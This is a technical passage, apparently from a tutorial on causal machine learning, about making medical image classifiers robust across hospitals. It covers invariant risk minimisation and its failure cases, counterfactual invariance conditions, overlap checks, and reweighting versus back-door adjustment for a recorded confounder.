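The intersection of the passing sets is empty even in the two-site example. If X1 is invariant, {X1} passes and {X2} fails. The pair {X1, X2} also fails, because when the features agree they are right 92% of the time at site A and 96% at site B. But the empty set passes, because half of the patients at each site have Y = 1, so no variable is in every passing set. The method would name X1 if X1 equalled 1 for half the patients at site A and 80% of those at site B, because Y would then equal 1 for 50%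 and 65% of patients and the empty set would fail. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives a related general result that the direct causes are the smallest of the invariant sets, provided the environments meet two separate conditions.

An empty output is less of a problem for someone who only wants a good classifier, since {X1} passed and predicts better than using no variables. The bigger obstacles are that p variables have 2^p subsets to test, and that the variables in an image are pixels, and no single pixel causes anything by itself.

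### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with a search over learned features. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier g turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the pair with the lowest total risk for which g is the best possible classifier on those features at every site:

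$$\min_{\Phi,\,g}\ \sum_{e} R^e(g\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\in\arg\min_{\bar g} R^e(\bar g\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every site } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the risk at site e. Suppose Φ keeps information about the scanner, and scanner type predicts pneumonia better at one hospital than at another. Then the best g differs between the hospitals, so Φ violates the constraint.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean training a new classifier for each site every time Φ changes, so Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a penalty that would do the same job. The obvious choice is the squared distance between g and each site's best classifier, but this jumps at exactly the solution they want. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier enlarges its coefficient to compensate, right up to the point where the feature disappears. The slope of the risk does not have this problem.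 If g is the best classifier at a site, a small change to g cannot lower the risk there, so the slope is zero. Since g can undo any rescaling of Φ, they also fix g to be multiplication by a number t = 1 and let Φ be the whole predictor. The practical method, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dt}R^e(t\,\Phi)\Big|_{t=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

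We can compute the penalty in the two-feature example by coding the features and the label as +1 and −1 and using half the squared error as the loss. For a predictor aX2, the slope at site e is a(a − ρₑ), where ρₑ is the average of X2·Y at that site, or twice the accuracy of X2 minus one. If X1 is invariant, ρₑ is 0.6 at site A and 0.8 at site B, so only a = 0 makes both slopes zero. For a predictor aX1, the corresponding average is 0.5 at both sites, so a = 0.5 also makes both slopes zero, with a loss of 0.375.

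Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, an image version of almost exactly this problem. The shape of a handwritten digit predicts a binary label 75% of the time. Its colour, red or green, predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM classified 17.1% of the test images correctly, and IRM 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0%, and no classifier based on shape alone could exceed 75%.

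This is a large improvement, but the comparison favours IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's training settings in the experiment were chosen by test performance, while ERM's were chosen arbitrarily. When they drew settings at random for both, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose among the IRM models by training objective, as a developer would have to, the chosen model did notably worse on the test set than always predicting zero.

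### Setting the number of sites to one

With one site, the empty set always passes the test of invariant causal prediction, because there is no second distribution of Y to compare with the first. The method therefore returns the empty set, and Peters and colleagues state that it then makes no claim about which variables are causal.

With only one site, IRM gives the ERM solution. Let $\hat f$ be the predictor with the lowest risk at that site. Suppose Φ is the identity, which passes the input on unchanged, and g is $\hat f$. The constraint requires g to be the best classifier at the site, which $\hat f$ is by definition. No other predictor has a lower risk, so $\hat f$ solves the IRM problem. It also solves IRMv1 for any value of λ, provided the model can rescale its output, as a network with an ordinary final layer can. If the slope at t = 1 were not zero, a slightly larger or smaller multiple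 of $\hat f$ would have a lower risk, and $\hat f$ would not be the ERM solution. So $\hat f$ minimizes the risk and makes the penalty zero.

In the two-feature example, the average of X2·Y over the pooled records is 0.7, so 0.7·X2 has no penalty. Its loss is 0.255, well below the 0.375 of the best predictor based on X1. The ERM solution uses both features, has a loss of 0.218 and always predicts the same class as X2. If X1 is the invariant feature, the ERM classifier's accuracy falls to 10% at the new hospital, and increasing λ does not prevent this.

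Other invariance methods also add a comparison between sites to ordinary training, and that comparison drops out in the same way. One variant of IRM penalises the variance of the risks $R^e$ across sites, which is zero when there is only one site. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of the site risks. With one site, this is the average loss over all of that hospital's patients, so group DRO is ERM unless the developer has some other way to divide the patients into groups.

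*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) describes domain-adversarial training as learning features that predict the label but not the domain. The method trains a second network to identify the site from the features. With only one site, this network assigns that site a probability of 1 for every image, so its loss is zero whatever the features are, and it does not influence which features the classifier learns.

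Randomly splitting the records into two artificial sites does not help because both halves follow the same distribution, as Arjovsky and colleagues note. Any difference between them is sampling noise, which affects stable and unstable features alike. If the slope condition is enforced exactly, such noise can even cause the useful features to be removed. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the invariant predictor and changed their probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample. After that change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the slope condition exactly.

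An experiment by Zhou and colleagues on Colored MNIST does not fully fit the derivation. They trained ERM and IRM on environments in which colour was equally informative, which should make the environments equivalent to a single site. IRM still had a worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of label and colour where the model did worst) of 61%, against 54% for ERM. Since the penalty cannot provide information about which feature is stable in this setting, it may simply regularize the network when data are limited. When the environments differed strongly, worst-group accuracy rose to 84% for IRM and 76% for ERM.

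### The Rosenfeld threshold

A second site is necessary, but it may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many sites IRM needs in a simple model. The label Y is +1 or −1, with the same frequencies at every site. The invariant features V have a normal distribution with mean Yμ and variance σ², where μ and σ² are the same at every site. The spurious features W (called environmental features in the paper) have d dimensions and a normal distribution with mean Yμₑ and variance σₑ², where μₑ and σₑ² depend on the site. The input X is a linear mixture of V and W from which both can be recovered, and each site supplies unlimited data.

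If the number of sites m is greater than d, the linear IRM solution is the best invariant predictor, except in some degenerate cases. If m is d or less and the means μₑ are linearly independent, the solution relies on W and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

The reason comes down to counting equations. Combine the spurious features into a single number p·W, where p is a direction of length one. The best coefficient for this number at site e is 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ². It looks invariant if it is the same at every site, that is, if some constant τ satisfies

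$$\frac{p\cdot\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}=\tau\qquad\text{for every site } e.$$

For a given τ, these are m linear equations in the d unknown components of p (whose length can be adjusted afterwards), so they have a solution whenever m is at most d and the means are linearly independent. Suppose two hospitals each have two spurious features with variance 1. Among patients with pneumonia, the features' means are 1 and 3 at the first hospital and 3 and 1 at the second. Each feature's mean differs between the hospitals, but their sum has a mean of 4 at both, so it appears invariant. At a third hospital where both means are −1, the sum has a mean of −2 and favors the wrong diagnosis.

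One site gives only one equation, so a single spurious dimension is enough to make IRM fail. The linear independence condition on the means then only requires μₑ to be nonzero, which is true of any spurious feature that predicts the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, at or below the threshold, a predictor using *only* spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor at every training site where the spurious signal is strong enough. Guarantees for more complex models also need many sites. For data generated by polynomials of degree p in n dimensions, Ahuja and colleagues assume on the order of nᵖ sites.

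Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even more than d sites may not help when X is a non-linear function of V and W. They construct a predictor that uses only V when an input's spurious features are close to the average for some training site, and otherwise follows ERM. In high dimensions, all but an exponentially small fraction of the training data lie close to one of these averages, so the predictor matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all of the training data and its IRM penalty is tiny. At a new site whose average is far from those of the training sites, it behaves like ERM on nearly every patient. If the spurious association has also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

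The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Data from hospitals that use similar scanners for different mixes of patients overlap much more.

### When the practical penalty fails

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure that occurs even with two binary features and unlimited data. It comes from the difference between IRM and its practical version, IRMv1. IRM rules out a predictor if *any* new classifier on the same features would do better at some site, but the slope in IRMv1 only detects improvements from multiplying every prediction by the same number.

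In their example, X1 is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, and X2 is wrong 20% of the time at one training site and 25% at the other. The loss is again half the squared error. Let u be the prediction when both features are +1, and v the prediction when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. At a site where X2 is wrong with probability β, the slope is

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)u^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)v^2-(0.9-\beta)u-(\beta-0.1)v.$$

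This expression is linear in β, so a predictor with zero slope at two different sites has zero slope at all of them. The coefficient of β is (u − v)(1 − 0.8(u + v)). It is zero if u = v, when the predictor ignores X2, or if u + v = 1.25. The second condition allows a predictor with u ≈ 0.956 and v ≈ 0.294, which depends heavily on X2. This predictor has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so the practical version selects it when λ is very large. Adding more sites with β below 0.28 does not change the choice.

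At a test site where X2 is wrong 90% of the time, the true invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18, ERM 0.28 and the practical version of IRM 0.38. All three agree on the class of every input because X1 is the stronger feature, so they are equally accurate and their losses differ only because of how confident their predictions are. In neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST, the practical penalty did about as well as ERM, rather than worse, but it no longer gave the benefit seen in the original experiment.

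### The case for two sites

Two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, where colour is a single spurious dimension (d = 1), so two sites meet Rosenfeld's threshold. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments are often enough. Kamath and colleagues prove a matching result for the family of two-feature problems in which X1 is equally reliable everywhere. If the method uses the full IRM constraint, any two distinct sites determine the same invariant predictors as the whole family. It is hard to know in advance whether two real hospitals would be enough, because their images may differ in text, contrast, resolution and patient position all at once.

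Later work has also reduced the number of sites needed. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use Rosenfeld's linear model but compare the spread of the data as well as the averages. Within each class, the covariance of X at site e is σ²AAᵀ + σₑ²BBᵀ, where A and B are the matrices that mix V and W into the input. Subtracting one site's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves a multiple of BBᵀ, which reveals the spurious directions however many there are. This takes only two sites, as long as σₑ² differs between them, but one site is not enough because there is no second covariance to subtract. Their second method uses the averages of k classes and needs d/k + 1 sites, rounded up, so at least two. For regression, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise finds that differences between environments can,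 in certain cases, identify invariant predictors that identical environments leave undetermined.

Some recent methods don't assume that the invariant features relate to the label in the same way everywhere. That assumption is often doubtful in medicine, and label shift alone can break it. In the running example, an infected-looking image means pneumonia 56% of the time where prevalence is 30%, but 25% of the time where it is 10%, so even the lung signs would fail an invariance test across those two hospitals. Slavutsky and Blei consider hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, where no representation may be invariant. They give each site its own random shift in the predictions, estimate how much the shifts vary and average over them, aiming for good average performance at new sites rather than a low worst-case risk. Estimating that variation requires several sites, because a single site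 provides only one shift.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the label's mechanism to change but look for a stable feature among those the label causes. The feature's average, given the label and certain other features, must be the same at every site. They learn that average from labelled data, then observe the feature in unlabelled data from the new site and solve for the label probabilities, much as Lipton and colleagues solve for prevalence. Their method uses several training sites to find a suitable feature, but the average can then be estimated from any one of them. A developer who already knew of such a feature could therefore manage with one labelled site and unlabelled images from the new hospital.

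## Deciding which recorded variables can replace other sites

A hospital's own records can sometimes substitute for data from a second site. For their study of hip fractures, Badgeley and colleagues had details of the scan and the order, as well as each patient's sex, age, body mass index, pain and recent falls. Their networks predicted each of 19 such variables better than chance from the X-ray alone, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for the priority of the order. Fifteen of the 19 were also associated with fracture, so a classifier could use them as shortcuts.

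However, making the classifier ignore all 19 variables would be a mistake. Older people break their hips more often at every hospital, so a developer may want the classifier to use age. The developer should find out why each variable is associated with the label before training, in order to decide what to keep.

### Placing each variable in the graph

Castro and colleagues recommend reconstructing how staff chose the patients, took the images and assigned the labels before drawing the causal graph. For each variable, the developer can ask whether changing it would change the image, whether changing it would change the label, and whether changing the label would change it. If the answers don't explain why the variable and the label are associated, then either the two share a common cause or both affected which patients entered the data, which is called selection. For the pneumonia classifier,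 the answers might be as follows.

| Record | Likely place in the graph | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Alters the image; goes with pneumonia because of hospital policy | Make the classifier ignore it |
| Technician, if the rota is unrelated to illness | Alters the image through positioning; unrelated to pneumonia | Make the classifier ignore it, at no cost |
| Age, sex | Affect both the risk of pneumonia and the look of the chest | Usually keep |
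| Ward, order priority | Partly effects of the disease, since sicker patients get priority | Keep only if other hospitals follow similar rules |
| Referral route | Affects who gets an X-ray at all | Check for selection |
| Date | Stands for changes in season, staff and equipment | Use as metadata |

Age is a direct cause of the label. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes ordinary training as appropriate when groups differ for biological reasons, and suggests that developers should sometimes encourage a model to use such information. The same care applies to a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Bone density is an example, because age weakens bone, and weak bone breaks more easily and looks different on an X-ray. A hip-fracture classifier that ignored every effect of age would have to ignore bone density too.

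Variables that the label affects are harder to categorize because they are often informative but depend on local practice. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from prescriptions for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. If a clinic prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is near, so a model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes it early. In another of their examples, doctors draw marks around suspicious skin lesions, but some doctors mark lesions more readily than others.

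As with X1 and X2, one site's data cannot confirm that the graph is right, so the developer has to rely on people who know the hospital. But the developer can use the data to test whether the variable can be predicted from the image. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) predicted patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.99 from chest X-rays but only 0.64 from retinal photographs. They also trained models on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. Methods that remove an attribute from the learned features helped the disadvantaged group when the attribute was easy to predict from the image, but made accuracy substantially worse for both groups when it was hard to predict.

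Ignoring a variable can also make the classifier less accurate at the training hospital. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing an attribute that ordinary training would have used always discards information about the label. Removing it makes sense only if the developer expects its association with the label to change.

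### The two independence conditions

Suppose the developer decides that the classifier should ignore C. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this precisely. Let X(c) be the image that a patient would have had if C had been c, with everything else unchanged. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to C if, for essentially every patient,

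$$f(X(c))=f(X(c'))\quad\text{for all values } c, c'.$$

A hospital normally images each patient on only one scanner, so its records contain only one side of this equation. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that every invariant classifier must satisfy in single-site data. In the table, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

| Direction of the task | Why C and Y go together | Condition |
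|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Common cause, selection or both | $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$ |
| Causal | Common cause, without selection | $f(X)\perp C$ |
| Causal | Selection, without a common cause | $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$ |

If C is the scanner type, $f(X)\perp C$ means that the classifier flags the same share of patients on each type of scanner. The condition $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$ means that it flags the same share of sick patients on each type, and the same share of well patients. The condition for selection in a causal task also requires the association to be purely spurious, which means that the rest of the image adds nothing about Y once you know C and the part of the image that C does not affect. The theorem gives no condition for a causal task with both a common cause and selection.

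The difference comes from how the scanner, C, relates to V, the part of the image that C does not affect, such as the shape of a shadow in the lung. An invariant classifier can depend only on V. In an anti-causal task, V is associated with C only because both are associated with the disease, so the association disappears among patients with the same label. In a causal task with a common cause U, the arrows run V → Y ← U → C. V and C are then independent overall but associated among patients with the same label, because V and U are alternative explanations for that label.

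*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third condition, $Y\perp C\mid f(X)$, for causal tasks in which C and the input features determine who enters the data. The paper's example is a bank that has repayment records only for the people who chose to borrow from it. The condition means that people with the same prediction have the same risk, whatever their value of C.

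### An anti-causal and a causal hospital task

The running example is anti-causal, so the correct condition is $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$. The rule that uses only the lung signs satisfies it, because it flags 75% of sick patients and 25% of well ones on either scanner. No classifier based on the lung signs and the scanner satisfies the condition with fewer errors.

The lung rule violates $f(X)\perp C$. A larger share of patients on the portable scanner are sick, so the rule flags 57% of portable images but only 30% of fixed ones. To flag equal shares, a classifier would have to flag more healthy patients on the fixed scanner or fewer infected-looking lungs on the portable one. Among classifiers that flag equal shares in this example, the one with the fewest errors flags nobody, so it misses every case of pneumonia (30% of patients).

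For a causal task, suppose the classifier predicts whether a radiologist will recommend a follow-up scan after looking at the image. Half of all patients have a shadow on the lung, by day and by night. Senior radiologists work by day and recommend follow-up for 45% of patients with a shadow and 5% of those without. Trainees work at night and are more cautious, recommending it for 95% and 55%. Each shift handles half of the patients, and only the night shift uses the portable scanner. The shift is a common cause of scanner and label, so the correct condition is $f(X)\perp C$.

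ERM learns to predict follow-up for every portable image and no fixed image, and is wrong 25% of the time. A rule that uses only the shadow is wrong 30% of the time, but it flags half of the images from each scanner. It is the best classifier that satisfies $f(X)\perp C$. It violates $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$ because, among patients with a follow-up recommendation, 90% have a shadow by day, compared with 63% at night. The best classifier that satisfies $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$ flags 79% of fixed images with a shadow, every portable image with a shadow, and 21% of portable images without one. Enforcing $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$, which is the wrong condition here, therefore produces a classifier that depends on the scanner.

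The next table gives the error rates at the training hospital and at a second hospital where the association with the scanner is reversed. In the pneumonia task, the second hospital uses the portable scanner for 20% of sick patients and 80% of well ones. In the follow-up task, its senior radiologists work at night.

| Condition imposed | Pneumonia, training hospital | Pneumonia, reversed | Follow-up, training hospital | Follow-up, reversed |
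|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 15.5% | 39.5% | 25% | 75% |
| $f(X)\perp C$ | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$ | 25% | 25% | 28.9% | 39.5% |

In the follow-up task, the wrong condition looks slightly better than the right one at the training hospital, so a held-out test there would select the wrong one.

Experiments with real models also show that the choice matters. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to predict the scores of Amazon reviews, an anti-causal task, after altering the words "the" and "a" so that they carried a spurious signal. Changing that signal altered only 1.4% of predictions with a penalty for violating $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$, compared with 2.8% at best with a penalty based on $f(X)\perp C$. In a second anti-causal task, which used the natural sentiment of the reviews as C, the mismatched $f(X)\perp C$ penalty made the model more sensitive to changes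 in sentiment than it was with no penalty.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used photographs of toys in which the lighting depended on the type of object. Accuracy in a new environment was 72.7% with $f(X)\perp C$ and 79.7% with $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$. Also conditioning on the environment raised it to 85.4%, but that requires data from more than one environment. They prove that no single independence condition suits every dataset. Their tests for distinguishing types of association compare environments and work only in special cases, so a developer with one site has to rely on knowledge of how the data arose.

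### Why satisfying the condition does not prove invariance

In the follow-up task, a rule could flag shadows on fixed images and *clear* lungs on portable ones. It would flag half the images from each scanner, so it would satisfy $f(X)\perp C$, but every patient would get the opposite prediction on the other scanner. Training would not produce this rule because it is wrong half the time, but a network with thousands of features could learn less obvious versions that predict well.

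Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this problem is general. Invariance implies the independence conditions, but the conditions do not guarantee that predictions would stay the same for any minimum share of patients. In their simplest example, the output is binary and has the same distribution for both values of C. If a classifier flags a share q of patients on either scanner, the share whose predictions would stay the same could be anything from |1 − 2q| to 1. At q = 0.5, that range is 0 to 1. At q = 0.1, at least 80% of predictions would stay the same, but independence alone would not guarantee this minimum, which comes from how rarely the classifier flags anyone.

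Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example with a continuous score. If we take a normally distributed measurement, subtract the mean for the patient's scanner and divide by that scanner's standard deviation, the scores have the same distribution on both scanners. But a patient who scores 2 on one scanner would score 2ρ on average on the other, where ρ is the correlation between the scores one patient would get on the two scanners, and ordinary records do not determine ρ. Silva writes about fairness, where the variable may be a person's race and nobody can observe the score that person would have had if their race were different. A hospital, however, can estimate ρ by imaging some volunteers on both scanners.

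Anthis and Veitch treat the conditions as equivalent to invariance, but they assume that causal effects never cancel out exactly. This assumption may be reasonable for a natural process, but it is less convincing for a trained classifier, because a penalty on dependence encourages such cancellation.

Exact invariance may be impossible for images. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only inputs that C does not affect. If C affects every input, as a scanner affects every pixel, an invariant classifier must then give everyone the same answer.

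A classifier can sometimes be robust without being invariant. In the family of hospitals where only P(C | Y) changes, if $f(X)\perp C\mid Y$, the error rate among sick patients is the same on both scanners, and so is the error rate among well patients. The overall error is then the same at every hospital in the family, even if some patients would get a different prediction on the other machine. For a causal task with a common cause, Veitch and colleagues' guarantee for other sites applies only to invariant classifiers. It also requires the common cause to shift the label by the same amount whatever the image shows, as the trainees' extra 50 percentage points do.

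### Checking overlap

To compare scanners among patients with the same label, the developer needs overlap, and counting is enough to check it. With 1,000 patients, the running example gives these counts:

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 240 | 60 |
| No pneumonia | 140 | 560 |

All four cells contain patients. If the hospital had used the portable scanner for everyone with pneumonia, the records would not show what pneumonia looks like on the fixed machine, and no reweighting or penalty could supply that information. A nearly empty cell gives imprecise estimates. If the classifier's true error rate in a cell is 25%, an estimate from 60 patients has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, but an estimate from four patients has a standard error of 22 points. The developer should count patients rather than images, since Badgeley and colleagues' 23,602 radiographs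 came from 9,024 people.

Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case risk over sites with the same causal graph and the same P(Y) if there is overlap and the association is purely spurious. If the association is not purely spurious, the invariant classifier may discard information that would help at every site, such as bone density in the fracture example.

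Overlap becomes harder to get as the number of variables grows. If each of the 19 variables that Badgeley and colleagues recorded had two values, they would form more than a million combinations with the label, far more than the number of images. A developer therefore has to pick a few variables. The best candidates affect the image and are associated with the label for reasons likely to differ at other hospitals.

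### Matching records to methods

The classifier does not need the confounder C after deployment. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* assumes that developers have C during training and validation but not afterwards, and describes the problem as mathematically intractable if C is unrecorded and has no proxy. The table below shows which methods can be used with each kind of record.

| What the site has | What it permits |
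|---|---|
| A recorded confounder C, with enough patients in every cell | Reweighting or resampling, or a penalty based on the condition that fits the graph |
| A recorded confounder C, with an empty cell | Collecting the missing cases, or creating them if the effect of C on the image is known |
| A proxy S for an unrecorded confounder U | Methods that correct for U through S, under assumptions about how the two are related |
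| Metadata M, such as date or ward, that may reflect changing conditions | Methods that use M to infer environments, if M is informative enough |
| A known change that leaves the label alone, such as altered contrast | Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images |
| A cause of the label or a mediator whose relation to the label is stable | Ordinary training that keeps its signal |
| Only X and Y | Methods that rest on an assumption the data cannot test, or data from another site |

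## Removing a recorded confounder by reweighting or resampling

A hospital that recorded which scanner took each image can reweight its patients so that scanner type and pneumonia are unrelated in the weighted data. ERM then gains nothing by using scanner type as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

### Deriving the weights

Write Q for the distribution at the imitated hospital. Pneumonia should be as common there as at the training hospital, and so should portable scans, but the two should be independent, so Q(y, c) = P(y)P(c). Patients with a given label and scanner should produce the same images as before, so Q(x | y, c) = P(x | y, c). Each patient's weight is the ratio of the two joint distributions, and the term for the image cancels:

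$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(x\mid y,c)\,P(y)P(c)}{P(x\mid y,c)\,P(y,c)}=\frac{P(y)P(c)}{P(y,c)}=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid c)}.$$

The developer can compute this by counting labels and scanners, without any model of the images. Training then minimises the weighted loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i,c_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and the finished classifier needs only the image.

In the running example, the 240 pneumonia patients on the portable scanner get a weight of 0.475 each, and the 60 on the fixed one get 3.1. For patients without pneumonia, the weights are 1.9 (portable) and 0.775 (fixed). After weighting, patients with infected-looking lungs have a 56% chance of pneumonia on either scanner, and those with clear lungs have a 12.5% chance. ERM therefore learns the lung rule, which misclassifies 25% of patients at every hospital in the family where only P(C | Y) changes. A developer could also choose weights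 to match a hospital with the reverse association, but ERM would then learn the reverse shortcut.

Weighting stops the scanner from serving as evidence about the disease, but it does not make the classifier strictly invariant. If portable images are blurrier, the classifier may still make more errors on them, and its overall error will then depend on which patients each hospital sends to the portable machine.

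### What the weights cost

Suppose another hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom half have pneumonia and half had a portable scan. The weights are in brackets.

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 400 (0.625) | 100 (2.5) |
| No pneumonia | 100 (2.5) | 400 (0.625) |

P(y)P(c) is 0.25 in every cell, so the weight is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 in the large cells and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 in the small ones. Each cell then counts as 250 patients.

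The cost is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise average, assuming that losses vary by the same amount in every cell:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times0.625^2+200\times2.5^2}=640.$$

Downsampling reaches the same balance by discarding patients at random from the large cells. Here it keeps 100 patients per cell, or 400 in all. In general, downsampling to the proportions P(y)P(c) keeps n/w patients, where w is the largest weight. Upsampling instead repeats patients from the small cells. The copies contain no new information, so upsampling has nearly the same effect as weighting.

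By this count, weighting wastes less data than downsampling, but the count may be misleading for large neural networks. If a network fits every training image almost perfectly, its weighted loss is near zero whatever the weights are, so the weights may have little influence on the final model. Downsampling removes the association from the training data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites an earlier finding that, for models with far more parameters than needed, discarding majority examples can work where giving minority examples more weight fails.

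### Nearly empty and empty cells

The cost rises steeply as the association gets stronger.

| Cell counts | Weights | Effective sample size | Patients kept by downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 100, 100, 400 | 0.625 and 2.5 | 640 | 400 |
| 495, 5, 5, 495 | 0.505 and 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 500, 0, 0, 500 | 0.5 and undefined | None | 0 |

With only five patients in a cell, each counts as 50, so one wrong label makes a fifth of the evidence about that cell wrong. A network can also memorise the five images without learning what they have in common.

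More patients from the same hospital help here, although they don't help with the choice between X1 and X2. If the hospital had 100,000 patients, still with 1% in the small cells, the effective sample size would be nearly 4,000.

Adding more patients does not help if hospital policy keeps a cell empty, because P(y, c) is then zero and the weight for that cell is undefined. Software may not report an error, because it computes weights only for patients in the data. In the last row of the table, every patient gets a weight of 0.5. Equal weights have no effect, so the developer would train an ordinary ERM classifier and believe that the confounder had been removed.

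### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, leave the data as they are and change the prediction. They train a model of P(Y | X, C), which takes the confounder as an extra input, and then average its predictions over the confounder's overall distribution:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c).$$

The formula averages over all values of C, so a prediction for a new patient does not require that patient's own value. It is the back-door adjustment from causal inference, which estimates the effect of X on Y when C influences both. Landeiro and Culotta use it only to get predictions that control for C, and do not claim that words in a text cause its label.

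The causal direction of the task matters here too. In the follow-up task, which is causal, a shadow leads to follow-up for 45% of patients on the fixed scanner and 95% on the portable one, so the adjusted probability of follow-up is 70%. This is the correct probability for a hospital where senior radiologists and trainees use both scanners equally.

In the pneumonia task, among patients whose lungs look infected, 84% of those on the portable scanner have pneumonia, compared with 24% of those on the fixed one. Weighting these figures by the scanners' shares of 38% and 62% gives 47%, but the correct figure for a hospital where scanner and disease are unrelated is 56%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the adjusted classifier would flag nobody. The weighted average is wrong because P(Y | X, C) in an anti-causal task depends on how common pneumonia is among each scanner's patients, which changes between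 hospitals.

Reweighting, by contrast, assumes that patients with a given label and scanner have the same distribution of images at every hospital. This is false in the follow-up task because the label depends on who reads the image. The next table compares each method's probabilities with the correct ones at a hospital where scanner and label are unrelated.

| | Reweighting | Back-door adjustment | Correct |
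|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, infected-looking lungs | 56% | 47% | 56% |
| Pneumonia, clear lungs | 12.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Follow-up, shadow | 71% fixed, 86% portable | 70% | 70% |
| Follow-up, no shadow | 14% fixed, 29% portable | 30% | 30% |

The errors in this table are fairly mild. Reweighting still classifies every follow-up patient correctly at a cut-off of 0.5. Back-door adjustment still scores infected-looking lungs higher than clear ones, so a lower cut-off would correct its decisions.

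The back-door adjustment calculations also assume that the model gets information about the scanner only from C, not from the image. If the image reveals the scanner, the formula needs a prediction for an image from a portable scanner with C set to "fixed". That combination never occurs in the training data, so the prediction depends on the model's form instead.

Landeiro and Culotta use regularisation for this problem. Their model is a logistic regression on the words in a text, with a penalty on the square of each coefficient, plus two extra features that encode C. They give those two features a value of 10 instead of 1, so a small coefficient, which adds little to the penalty, can have a large effect. The model then attributes the confounder's influence to these features rather than to words associated with the confounder. When they predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or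 Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder, the coefficients of gendered words moved close to zero, while place-related words kept most of their weight. A deep network trained on images has no separate features comparable to words, so the method may work less well there.

In the Twitter experiment, Landeiro and Culotta sampled training and test sets to vary the association between gender and city. When the association differed greatly between the two sets, the stronger adjustment and downsampling were both about 20 percentage points more accurate than unadjusted logistic regression. When the association was the same in both sets, the stronger adjustment lowered accuracy by about two points at most.

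On 50,000 film reviews, downsampling was about ten points less accurate than the other methods. The task was to predict whether a review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only 5% of positive reviews were of horror films, so if half of all reviews are positive, the smallest cell has 1,250 reviews. Landeiro and Culotta downsampled to four equal cells, which would keep 5,000 of the full 50,000 reviews. Weighting by P(y)P(c)/P(y, c) would give an effective sample size of about 41,000, because it preserves the original proportion of horror films. Equal cells discard more data than necessary when the confounder is unevenly distributed. They also change the prevalence of the label, so the developer has to correct the classifier's probabilities afterwards.

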